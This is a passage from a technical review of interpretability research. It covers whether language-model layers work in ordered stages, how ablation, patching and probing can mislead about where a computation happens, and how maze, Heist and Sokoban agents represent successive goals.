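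If the layers followed a strict sequence, swapping two of them should ruin the model's output, since a model can't capitalise "slow" before it has found the word. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Only the first layer was indispensable in every model, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

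Lad and colleagues nevertheless proposed that language models work in four stages. The first joins pieces of words into whole words and names, the second builds up features of the text, the third turns these into candidates for the next token, and the last sharpens the choice between them. They described the boundaries as fuzzy and thought more than one stage could run at once. Swapping neighbouring layers is also a mild test of this idea, because if a stage takes up eight layers, swapping two of them doesn't change the order of the stages.

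Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran a harsher test in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They altered larger and larger parts of the middle of the 32-layer Llama2-7B without retraining it. Reversing or shuffling the layers lowered performance gradually and did less harm than removing them. Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer did by far the most harm. The middle layers therefore do different things, but most of what they do doesn't require a particular order.

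Nearly all of these changes reduced performance most on maths and abstract reasoning. When Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers in parallel and averaged their outputs, performance declined gradually on every test except maths word problems, where it collapsed. This is roughly what the stage view predicts, because the order of layers should matter most when one step depends on the result of another.

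More recent results also differ by kind of model. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reordered the layers of networks that make predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, accuracy fell from 80.6% with the layers in their trained order to 68.2% in reverse order and 65.0% when shuffled. In transformers, *No Free Swap* (2026) found that swapping two layers never disturbed the output more than replacing one with the other. A layer's function seems to matter at least as much as its position.

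*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) contrasts two ideas of what depth is for. Layers may build abstract representations out of simpler ones, or each may take a small step along a smooth path towards the answer. Repeating layers could help distinguish the two. If a layer performs one definite operation, running it twice should often hurt. For example, a layer that replaces a word with its opposite would turn "fast" into "slow", then back into "fast". If the layer only improves a rough guess, a second pass could help.

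Running layers a second time sometimes helps. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B answered more exam questions correctly when it ran layers 18 to 22 twice. This was the best of all the blocks tried, so part of the gain may be luck. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains, and in *From Growing to Looping* (2026) the best blocks to repeat were usually in the middle of the network. But *CircuitProbe* (2026) found consistent benefits only in models with fewer than 3 billion weights and losses in those with 7 billion or more, which is hard to reconcile with the result for Qwen3-8B. The gains suggest that some middle layers refine what is already there, but they are too small and inconsistent to show that most layers do.

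### Whether harder problems use more layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no sign that Llama 3.1 70B uses more layers for problems with more steps, though such problems ought to need more. For each layer, they measured how much the model's processing of later tokens changed when that layer was skipped. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these effects. If layers 10, 20 and 30 had effects of 1, 2 and 1, the average depth would be (10 + 40 + 30) / 4 = 20. This average was no higher for harder maths problems or for questions that required the model to combine more facts.

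Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the prediction for the current token but barely affected later ones. They concluded that these layers mostly adjust the probabilities of the next token and don't produce results for further reasoning. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 48-layer Qwen model from those of a 28-layer one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 of 28 and layer 24 of 48. The larger model seems to spread the same computation over more layers, without adding new steps at the end.

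Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, obtained similar results for Qwen models of four sizes. They looked for the depth at which layers switch from mostly erasing earlier information to strengthening it. With one exception, the switch came between 56% and 75% of the way through the model, whether the task was everyday common sense or competition maths. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth than the others.

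Both studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer. A model that writes out its working can spread the steps over many tokens, so each token may need little depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking for one-token answers. Models read short stories about families and had to name the relation between two people, which required combining two to ten stated relations. In several of the largest models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference, but they were also bad at the task. The difference was clearer after further training on these stories, especially when that training was not designed to preserve the models' general language ability.

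These results are evidence against the idea that a model gives each logical step its own band of layers and adds bands as a problem gets longer. They are compatible with a coarser order, in which a model first gathers and combines information and later settles on its output. The close match between layers at the same relative depth in two separately trained models is evidence for such an order. The boundaries between stages are blurred, because neighbouring layers can often be swapped and the point of transition varies with the input. The evidence supports the claim that "slow" tends to become available before "Slow", but not that a particular layer does the capitalising.

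## Whether the tests show where a computation happens

Supporters of localisation, distribution and successive stages rely largely on the same tests, so part of their dispute is about what a result means. If removing a layer does no harm, the layer may be irrelevant, or the rest of the network may have made up for the loss. If removing it does harm, a different set of parts might have passed the same test. Even a well-supported location may be a poor guide to where to change the network.

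### Damage that later layers make up for

The best evidence of compensation comes from language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, followed by a feed-forward part that processes each word separately. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the importance of these parts in a model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers first used the logit lens to measure a part's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the model's top-scoring word. Then they replaced that output with one from another prompt, let the later layers recompute their outputs, and measured how far the score fell.

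For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the part's direct effect, even though ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. After ablation of the attention part of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more than before. Late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, a part that directly contributes 10 points would appear from ablation to contribute only 3.

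Dropout would explain why a network develops backups, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a part, which favours networks that still work when that happens. They warn against concluding that a part is unimportant because ablating it has little effect. The warning matters most for the case for distribution, since much of that case consists of such results.

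Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything takes over at all. They studied four models that had to judge whether a statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength, λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite verdict. They found that a later part's contribution to the correct verdict roughly follows a straight line:

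contribution = own contribution + γλ

Suppose the part's own contribution is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model the part contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the correct verdict. With the signal removed, it contributes 1. The part follows the same rule in both states, and the ablation removes the −3 term, but anyone who compares only these two states will think a dormant backup has switched on.

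Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths left out of the fit, with a median error of 9% of each part's range. A backup that switched on only when the signal failed would have produced a bend in the line.

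A true backup supports the distribution view, because it means the network can do the job in two places. A counterweight normally opposes the result, so when its opposition weakens, this hides the damage but doesn't show that the network has a second copy. It isn't clear how common counterweights are in general, because the researchers chose parts that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

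Layers may also counteract each other all the time. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven language model families, a layer typically reverses part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes pushed in the direction of the missing contribution, which would look like repair. This can't fully explain repair, though, because the pattern is absent from GPT-2, the family with some of the best-documented backups.

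Those backups appear in a simple naming task. After a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, GPT-2-small should name Mary. Three attention heads do much of the work of writing the name, yet removing all three changes the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used this task to test a remedy. They removed the three main heads first and then looked for heads that had become more important:

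growth = effect of removing a head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact network

An irrelevant head has little effect on the answer in either the intact or the damaged network, while a backup head affects it only in the damaged one. Each layer of the arrow network described earlier behaves like a backup.

When Gong and colleagues ranked the heads by growth, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best ranking based only on the intact network did so 67% of the time. When they first removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, so the method found backups for the main heads in particular and not just generally sensitive heads. The method needs only two ablations per candidate, far fewer than testing every combination, but the researcher must already know the main heads.

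Growth doesn't show whether a head is a spare copy or a counterweight. In the same naming task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights. Either way, the main heads matter more than the first ablation suggested.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree without any repair

Compensation isn't needed to make the two methods conflict. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives the conflict for a network whose parts simply add their contributions to a score, with the sign of the score deciding the answer. Let c(A) be one part's contribution on input A and c(B) its contribution on input B. While the network processes B,

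change from patching in the activation from A = c(A) − c(B)

change from ablating the part = −c(B)

The effect of patching a part depends on how much its contribution differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on the size of its contribution on one of them. Either effect can be large when the other is small.

In one of Khemais's constructions, two parts each contribute 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, so the totals are 2 and −1. Patching either part from A into B gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating either part on B leaves −0.5, so the answer stays the same. A researcher who only patched would conclude that each part controls the answer, while one who only ablated would conclude that neither matters. If a part instead contributes −3 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it raises the total by 3 and can flip the answer.

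Khemais also found the conflict in small transformers trained to look up a value by its key, with a marker indicating whether the key was shown as it was or in disguise. In one network, patching the feed-forward part of the first layer flipped the answer in 85% of test pairs, but removing the corresponding directions from that part's weights still left 57% of the answers correct. Nearly all the errors came from using the disguised key as if it were the real one, so the ablation had damaged the step that undoes the disguise but not the lookup.

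The formulas are exact only if removing one part leaves the others unchanged. When Khemais removed several parts at once, the predictions got worse as the interactions between parts grew. Khemais withdrew an initial threshold, below which the theory had seemed reliable, after it failed on further combinations. The theory therefore explains why the tests can conflict, but researchers can't yet use it to determine whether a particular network is simple enough for the predictions to hold.

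### Two locations for one effect

Even if removing the parts a test identifies does serious harm, other parts might also have passed the test. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, investigated this in Mamba-2, a type of language model that carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. Each group of units, called a head, has a gate that controls how strongly each new word overwrites the summary. These gates are unusually active at boundaries such as the start of a text.

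They chose one set of heads whose gates respond specifically to the start of the text, and another simply by high activation. In the larger of two models, the sets had only 13 of 254 heads in common. Removing the first set raised the model's prediction error just after the start of a text by 1.70 nats more than removing random heads did, and removing the second raised it by 2.40. (A rise of 1 nat means that the model gives the correct next word about 2.7 times less probability.)

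The shared heads could have been responsible for both results. Jiang and Zhang therefore removed each set without them, and again compared the damage with that from random heads:

| Model and prediction tested | First set without shared heads | Second set without shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, start of text | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| Smaller, line breaks | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| Larger, start of text | +0.82 | −0.16 |
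| Larger, line breaks | +6.58 | +1.68 |

In every row, at least one set still does more harm than random heads, so the shared heads don't account for the whole effect. Both sets do so only in the last row, which is the clearest evidence that two entirely separate sets can each carry an effect. The other rows support the weaker claim that the first set a researcher finds may leave out heads that matter.

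Jiang and Zhang did not see this breakdown in the older Mamba-1 or in four transformers. They suspect it arises in Mamba-2 because one gate controls a whole group of units, though the models differ in other ways too. As a check, they suggest choosing a second set by a different rule and ablating the parts of the two sets that don't overlap, which takes two extra runs.

In very small networks, researchers can examine every candidate circuit, meaning every subset of parts that might reproduce the network's behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that had learned simple logical functions. They found that several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could support several interpretations of what it computed.

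A method that finds several circuits may still be working correctly. In the arrow network, both locations are correct, and reporting only one would be a mistake. Several interpretations of one circuit are harder to deal with, because the location is settled but the computation isn't. Méloux and colleagues raise the idea of requiring an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria, which can at least eliminate some candidates.

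### Information the network may not use

A probe can also succeed by detecting information that the network doesn't use. Control tasks don't rule this out, because they test the probe and not the network. Hewitt and Liang, who introduced control tasks, compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials.

The random labels in these tasks have also drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always gets the same label in the control task, which makes the control pure memorisation and unlike natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on the random labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. It was the least selective of the probes compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

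To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the signal that identified the part. Jiang and Zhang selected their first set of heads by the response of the heads' gates. Disturbing that response changed the prediction error by at most 0.16 nats, whereas silencing the output of the same heads changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads therefore affected the prediction mostly through something other than their gate response.

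Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, reports a more extreme case from biology. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in 30 million cells. Kendiukhov ranked its 324 attention heads by how well their attention patterns matched known cases of one gene regulating another, then removed the best ones. The outcome was how well the model could predict which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses another gene. The score is the chance that a gene that responds ranks above one that doesn't:

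| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |

Only the random removal had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. The obvious reading is that the top heads contain information about gene regulation that the model doesn't need for these predictions. Kendiukhov concludes that the useful signal is spread redundantly across the network.

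The model evidently uses those heads for something, because removing them changed its raw outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. The prediction task may be a poor test of their influence, since ranking genes by how much their activity varies, without any model, scores 0.881.

Kendiukhov also removed every head in layer 14, and the score stayed at exactly 0.704. This may not be evidence that layer 14 is unimportant. The intact score matches the one Kendiukhov obtained from the attention patterns in layer 13. If the ablation study also used those patterns to calculate its score, removing layer 14 couldn't have changed it, because a later layer can't affect an earlier one.

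### Finding a fact and changing it

One practical reason to find where a network stores a fact is to change that fact. If layer 17 stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, layer 17 seems the natural place to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, reproduces correctly.

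To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the name of the landmark, which reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in five neighbouring feed-forward parts at a time and measured the fraction of the lost probability that returned. This fraction is the tracing effect, so a rise to 0.462 would give an effect of 0.5. To edit the fact, they used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one feed-forward part so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

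Tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. In layer 6, the usual place to apply ROME, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

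Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It helped most with a rather artificial goal, making the model give the right answer to the same noisy input that the tracing had used.

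Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Residual connections add each layer's output to a shared sum, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. On this account, tracing shows where the information travels in the unedited model, while the success of an edit depends on where new information can override the old. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge could behave differently.

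Researchers still commonly locate a computation before intervening on it. Zhang and colleagues organised their 2026 survey of more than 200 papers around that sequence. Locating the computation first can help, and researchers have used a location to guide the redesign of at least one robot policy. But the location alone doesn't show that a change there will work better than a change elsewhere, so researchers who rely on it should also test changes in other layers.

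### Lesions of a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the approach on a system that people already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, as it ran three video games. They disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Jonas and Kording said it would be misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", as the logic of lesion studies might suggest, because transistors carry out small general operations, such as part of an addition. One game may happen to need an operation that the other two don't.

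Even a double dissociation could mislead here. Removing one transistor might stop only Donkey Kong, and removing another might stop only Space Invaders, even though neither transistor is specialised for a game. In a policy, a unit that only limits the cart's speed might similarly look like a swing-up unit if swinging up is the only test that requires high speed.

The analogy is limited because engineers designed the chip from reusable operations, whereas training could give a network parts that really do serve one task. Three games are also a small sample of what a chip can do. If the researchers had tested more programs, they would probably have found others that needed the same transistor. A more direct test would be to feed chosen numbers into an adder and observe that it produces their sum, which would show the operation itself and not only which games fail without it.

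### What a combination of tests can establish

Suppose a researcher suspects that layer 5 of a pole-balancing policy supplies the pole's angle. A probe that outperforms its controls would show that the angle can be read from that layer. The researcher could then shift the layer's activations only along the direction that the probe reads, in small steps within their normal range, and record the force on the cart. If the force changes as it would for a pole at each new angle, and equally large shifts in other directions have no such effect, the policy is using that signal. This is a fairly strong conclusion, but the angle could also affect the force through other routes.

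The researcher could look for substitutes by removing the signal in trials that start with the pole upright, then ablating the other layers in turn to see whether any has become more important. Testing a second set of candidates, chosen by a different rule, would provide another check. If the researcher finds nothing either way, they can reasonably claim that balancing depends on the signal in layer 5 and that no substitute has been found. Separate scores for swinging up, and for balancing at different speeds and with different poles, would show whether the signal is specific to balancing.

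The angle might still come from layer 2 and pass through layer 5 on the residual connection. To find out where it arises, the researcher would have to patch what each layer adds, as well as the running total. To correct a wobble, the researcher would still need to edit several layers and compare the results.

Negative results support much narrower claims. If ablating layer 5 does no harm, the policy can balance without that layer's normal output, at least with the replacement value and starting positions tested. To conclude that layer 5 normally plays no part in balancing, the researcher would also need to find that changing its signal leaves the movement unchanged and that the layer doesn't become important when other parts are removed.

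## Where maze and puzzle agents keep successive goals

The pole-swinging agent's single return could not show which skill an ablation had damaged. Damage to a particular skill is easier to identify in mazes and puzzles, where the goals are objects on a board and observers can see which one the agent goes for. If each goal had its own part of the network, changing that part should affect only the agent's pursuit of that goal.

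### Eleven channels for one piece of cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, examined an agent with only one object to find. Its policy network has 15 convolutional layers and moves through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances, including the one from the cheese to the corner, correctly predicted whether the policy would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese would have been right in 71.4%.

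One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these maps and found eleven channels whose positive values followed the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the junction where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

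Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to another part of the maze. To measure this, the researchers took the probability of each correct move on the direct route to a target square and calculated

path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Mini and colleagues scored each route by the geometric mean of its step probabilities, so a two-step route with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36 = 0.6. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. They called the network's representation of the goal redundant and distributed.

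The eleven channels share a layer because that is the layer the researchers searched. In a later experiment on the same network, probes on most layers detected with perfect accuracy whether an empty maze contained cheese. The cheese and the corner are also competing goals, and the agent never has to reach one before pursuing the other.

### Three keys in the same channels

A follow-up study used Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, then red), and each key opens a lock on the way to a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network than the cheese agent's, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The network mastered the game after about 800 million training steps.

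The same channels responded to the blue key, the green key, the red key and the gem, but at different average levels. To look for separate blue-key and green-key channels, which the cheese result might lead one to expect, the researchers built a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At every step of the agent's walk, they ran the network on four versions of the scene that differed only in which object was there.

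As the agent walked, these averages rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next. A constant difference does not affect a correlation. If a channel takes the values −9, −8 and −6 for one object and −5, −4 and −2 for another, the correlation is perfect, but the level still distinguishes the objects. Some of the correlation was inevitable because the four scenes were otherwise identical, so the difference in level is more informative.

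The researchers built a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm, so that the agent could collect the objects in any order. Without intervention, it took the blue key first in 93% of trials. They then made a crude change, adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, and the agent took the green key first in 94% of trials. The added number is the same at every position on the map, so it contains no information about where the green key is. The agent still had to find the key, so the change altered its choice of target but left its ability to navigate intact.

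A possible explanation came from following the activations over whole episodes. In many channels, strongly negative values cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When it collects an object, the values around that object jump towards zero. In one episode, one channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Adding 4.8 to the starting value gives −7.8, a level that normally occurs only later in the game. The rest of the network may then respond as it would if the blue key were already gone.

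The researchers tested this by setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent could still walk into those arms, but it went to the remaining one every time. When they shuffled the objects between the arms, it still avoided the zeroed regions. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce the effect. Zeroing the activations gives stronger evidence than adding a constant, because zero is within their normal range. The results also indicate that the network separates the goals by their positions on the map rather than by channel or layer.

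The researchers could not predict how much to add to or subtract from the activation to select a given object, and had to try many values. Larger additions did not select the green key, then the red key, then the gem, as they would if activation were a simple scale from first goal to last. In the last convolutional layer, the agent went for the red key most often when the researchers subtracted 5.8, and then in only 52% of trials. In an earlier layer, adding 0.30 sent it to the red key in 75% of trials. The gem was easiest to select from the first layer, where the best setting reached 50%, compared with 3% in the last convolutional layer.

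The researchers also considered whether each channel mixed several signals, each dedicated to one object. Sparse autoencoders should have separated such a mixture, but the resulting features were shared between objects much as the channels were. When the researchers overwrote single features or channels to redirect the agent, though, most of the values that worked were far above normal.

In the first layer, however, five channels each identified blue keys with more than 90% accuracy, another five did so for red keys, and three did so for the gem. The network therefore seems to detect the objects separately and combine the signals afterwards.

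### First the target, then the direction

The researchers also trained linear probes on each layer, one to report the current target and one to report the direction in which to move:

| Layer | Current target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
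| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

Accuracy for the target peaks at 99.3% in the third of the four convolutional layers listed, and accuracy for the direction peaks at 67.3% in the second fully connected layer. The researchers concluded that the network first identifies the goal and then computes how to reach it.

This is compatible with the keys sharing channels. When the agent turns from the blue key to the green one, the same channels in the convolutional layers carry the new target at a different activation level, and the same later layers turn it into a move. Each layer carries its own kind of information, whose value depends on the key. On this account, destroying layer 3a would impair the pursuit of every object, and no layer's loss would affect only the green key. The study doesn't report removing whole layers, so this remains a prediction.

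The evidence for the two stages is weaker than the evidence for sharing. Direction is only 3.7 points easier to read at its peak than in layer 3a, with a dip in between. The decline in information about the target is a clearer trend. The results for the first and last layers are also odd. A probe on the whole first layer could have relied on the channels that detect keys, so its 20% score may reflect a badly trained probe. And if the agent's action comes from the last layer, it is hard to see why the direction should be unreadable there.

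The study also gives no score for a probe given only the maze image. The keys still on the board determine which one comes next, so a probe could predict the target just by detecting the remaining keys. Only the interventions show that the network uses such information to choose its target.

The researchers also caution that they studied one game and one small network, and took most results from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one moment in training. The negative regions also appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels shifted. Large additions to the activations push them outside their normal range, so they may redirect the agent through a mechanism that it never uses in ordinary play.

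### A plan for four boxes

Sokoban requires the agent to look further ahead. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board. Before every move, the agent runs through all three layers three times, so it performs nine steps of computation with only three sets of weights.

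The researchers trained one probe to predict, for each square, which direction the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never). A second probe predicted which side the agent would next step onto the square from. Each probe's only input was the 32 activations at that square, so with five possible answers it had 160 weights.

Both probes did far better than probes given the original board, and almost equally well in all three layers. Each layer therefore contained a forecast for the whole board, including pushes that the agent would make much later. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the forecasts in every layer became more accurate over the 15 additional runs through the network.

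To find out whether the agent acts on these forecasts, they built levels with a short route and a long one. In one layer at a time, they added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the first move of the long route at the square where it begins. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The success rates were:

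| Route and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Researchers can redirect the agent by intervening on any of the three layers, though intervening on the later layers works better for boxes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network refines one plan from layer to layer.

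Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how this refinement happens in another network of the same design. They inspected all 96 of its memory channels and found that 59 held planned moves. A channel for pushing right is active at every square from which the agent plans to push a box right. Of the 20 channels that each track pushes in one direction, nine are in the first layer, seven in the second and four in the third.

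The network starts its plan by marking a few squares next to the boxes and the targets. Its weights then extend each path forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase a dead end. If a square has two candidate directions, the stronger suppresses the weaker. One convolution can extend a path by only one square, so repeating the same operation in every layer lets the plan grow by several squares before each move.

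The researchers tested the channels by setting each channel's remembered values to zero and letting the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to all 59 planning channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Resetting a random 37 of the planning channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

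Such a plan is hard to describe as localised in a layer, since every layer holds a version of it and changing any one version can redirect the agent. It isn't fully distributed either, because different channels handle pushing right and pushing up, though the same channels serve all four boxes. As in Heist, the goals have separate locations on the map of the board, but the same parts of the network handle them.

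The network works only partly in successive stages. The eight channels that pick out the agent's next move are all in the third layer, so a last step turns the plan into an action. Before that, the layers mostly repeat the same work, and the third passes its results back to the first.

The order of goals matters most when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A single map can't easily hold both pushes, and the network uses separate channels for the near and distant future. It stores the later push in a channel for moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. Once the agent has made the first push, the later one appears in a channel for about the next ten moves. The longer-range channel is the closest thing in these agents to a separate place for a later goal, but it holds whatever comes later and isn't reserved for any particular box.

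Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more networks trained from different starting weights, a check the Heist study did not attempt. All five networks have the same design and play the same game. We know fairly well how this agent stores its plans for several boxes, but the researchers could not explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second, and then returns to the first.

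### Hidden sub-goals in a model that predicts actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (December 2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues studied networks that had learned from other agents' behaviour. In their simpler task, an agent on a 7 × 7 grid has to step on coloured squares in a given order, and each sub-goal is a fixed pair of colours. A six-layer transformer learned to predict the agent's next action from what had happened so far, without being told which sub-goal the agent was pursuing.

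Linear probes could still read the current sub-goal. Their accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% roughly halfway through the network, and stayed fairly high after that. Guessing among the four possible sub-goals would give about 25%. High accuracy is hard to reach because an observer often can't tell where the agent is heading at the start of a new sub-goal. The probes assigned more probability to the correct sub-goal as the agent's movements revealed where it was going.

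The researchers then tried to set the sub-goal themselves. They left the network's weights unchanged and inserted a small controller at one layer, which altered the activations e there according to

new e = e + U e

where U is a table of weights, trained separately for each sub-goal. If e is (2, 1) and U adds half of the first value to the second, the result is (2, 2). For (0, 1) the same controller would change nothing, so its effect depends on what the layer currently contains.

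Kobayashi and colleagues switched these controllers on one after another, in the right order, and the network completed sequences longer than any in its training that combined the sub-goals in new ways. It succeeded most often when they inserted the controller near the middle of the network. The same was true in a second task, where a simulated four-legged robot walks to coloured areas and the network sets the torque at each of its eight joints.

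Sub-goals were readable from the middle of the network almost to its end, but easiest to control from the middle. This is plausibly because the network needs several layers to turn "go to blue" into a single movement, and too few remain when a command is inserted near the output. The result doesn't show that the network forms its own sub-goals in the middle layer. The researchers trained the controllers to produce the desired behaviour, and, as Hase and colleagues found with facts in language models, a good place to insert new information isn't necessarily where the old information was.

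The most ambitious part of the study did without labels for the sub-goals. A second network, the metacontroller, learned both to generate controllers and to decide when to change them. At each step it calculated

current command = β × new command + (1 − β) × previous command

The old command continues when β is near 0, and the new one replaces it when β is near 1. After training, β was close to 0 most of the time and jumped towards 1 when the agent's sub-goal changed, although nothing in the training had marked those moments. This worked only if the original network stayed fixed. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning.

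Kobayashi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to choose among these commands instead of among single movements. The agent received a reward only for completing a whole sequence, which it would have done about once in a million attempts by varying its individual actions. Standard methods learned nothing useful within a million episodes, while the new method reached a high success rate. Individual commands were less reliable, and switching on "go to blue" partway through a walk raised the robot's rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. The researchers advise caution because they designed the tasks to consist of reusable sub-goals.

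### Agents whose goals are harder to find

Probing has also failed to find goals. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a transformer with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Probes on its activations predicted its apparent goals accurately, but probes given only the agent's observations did just as well. Adding the activation probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

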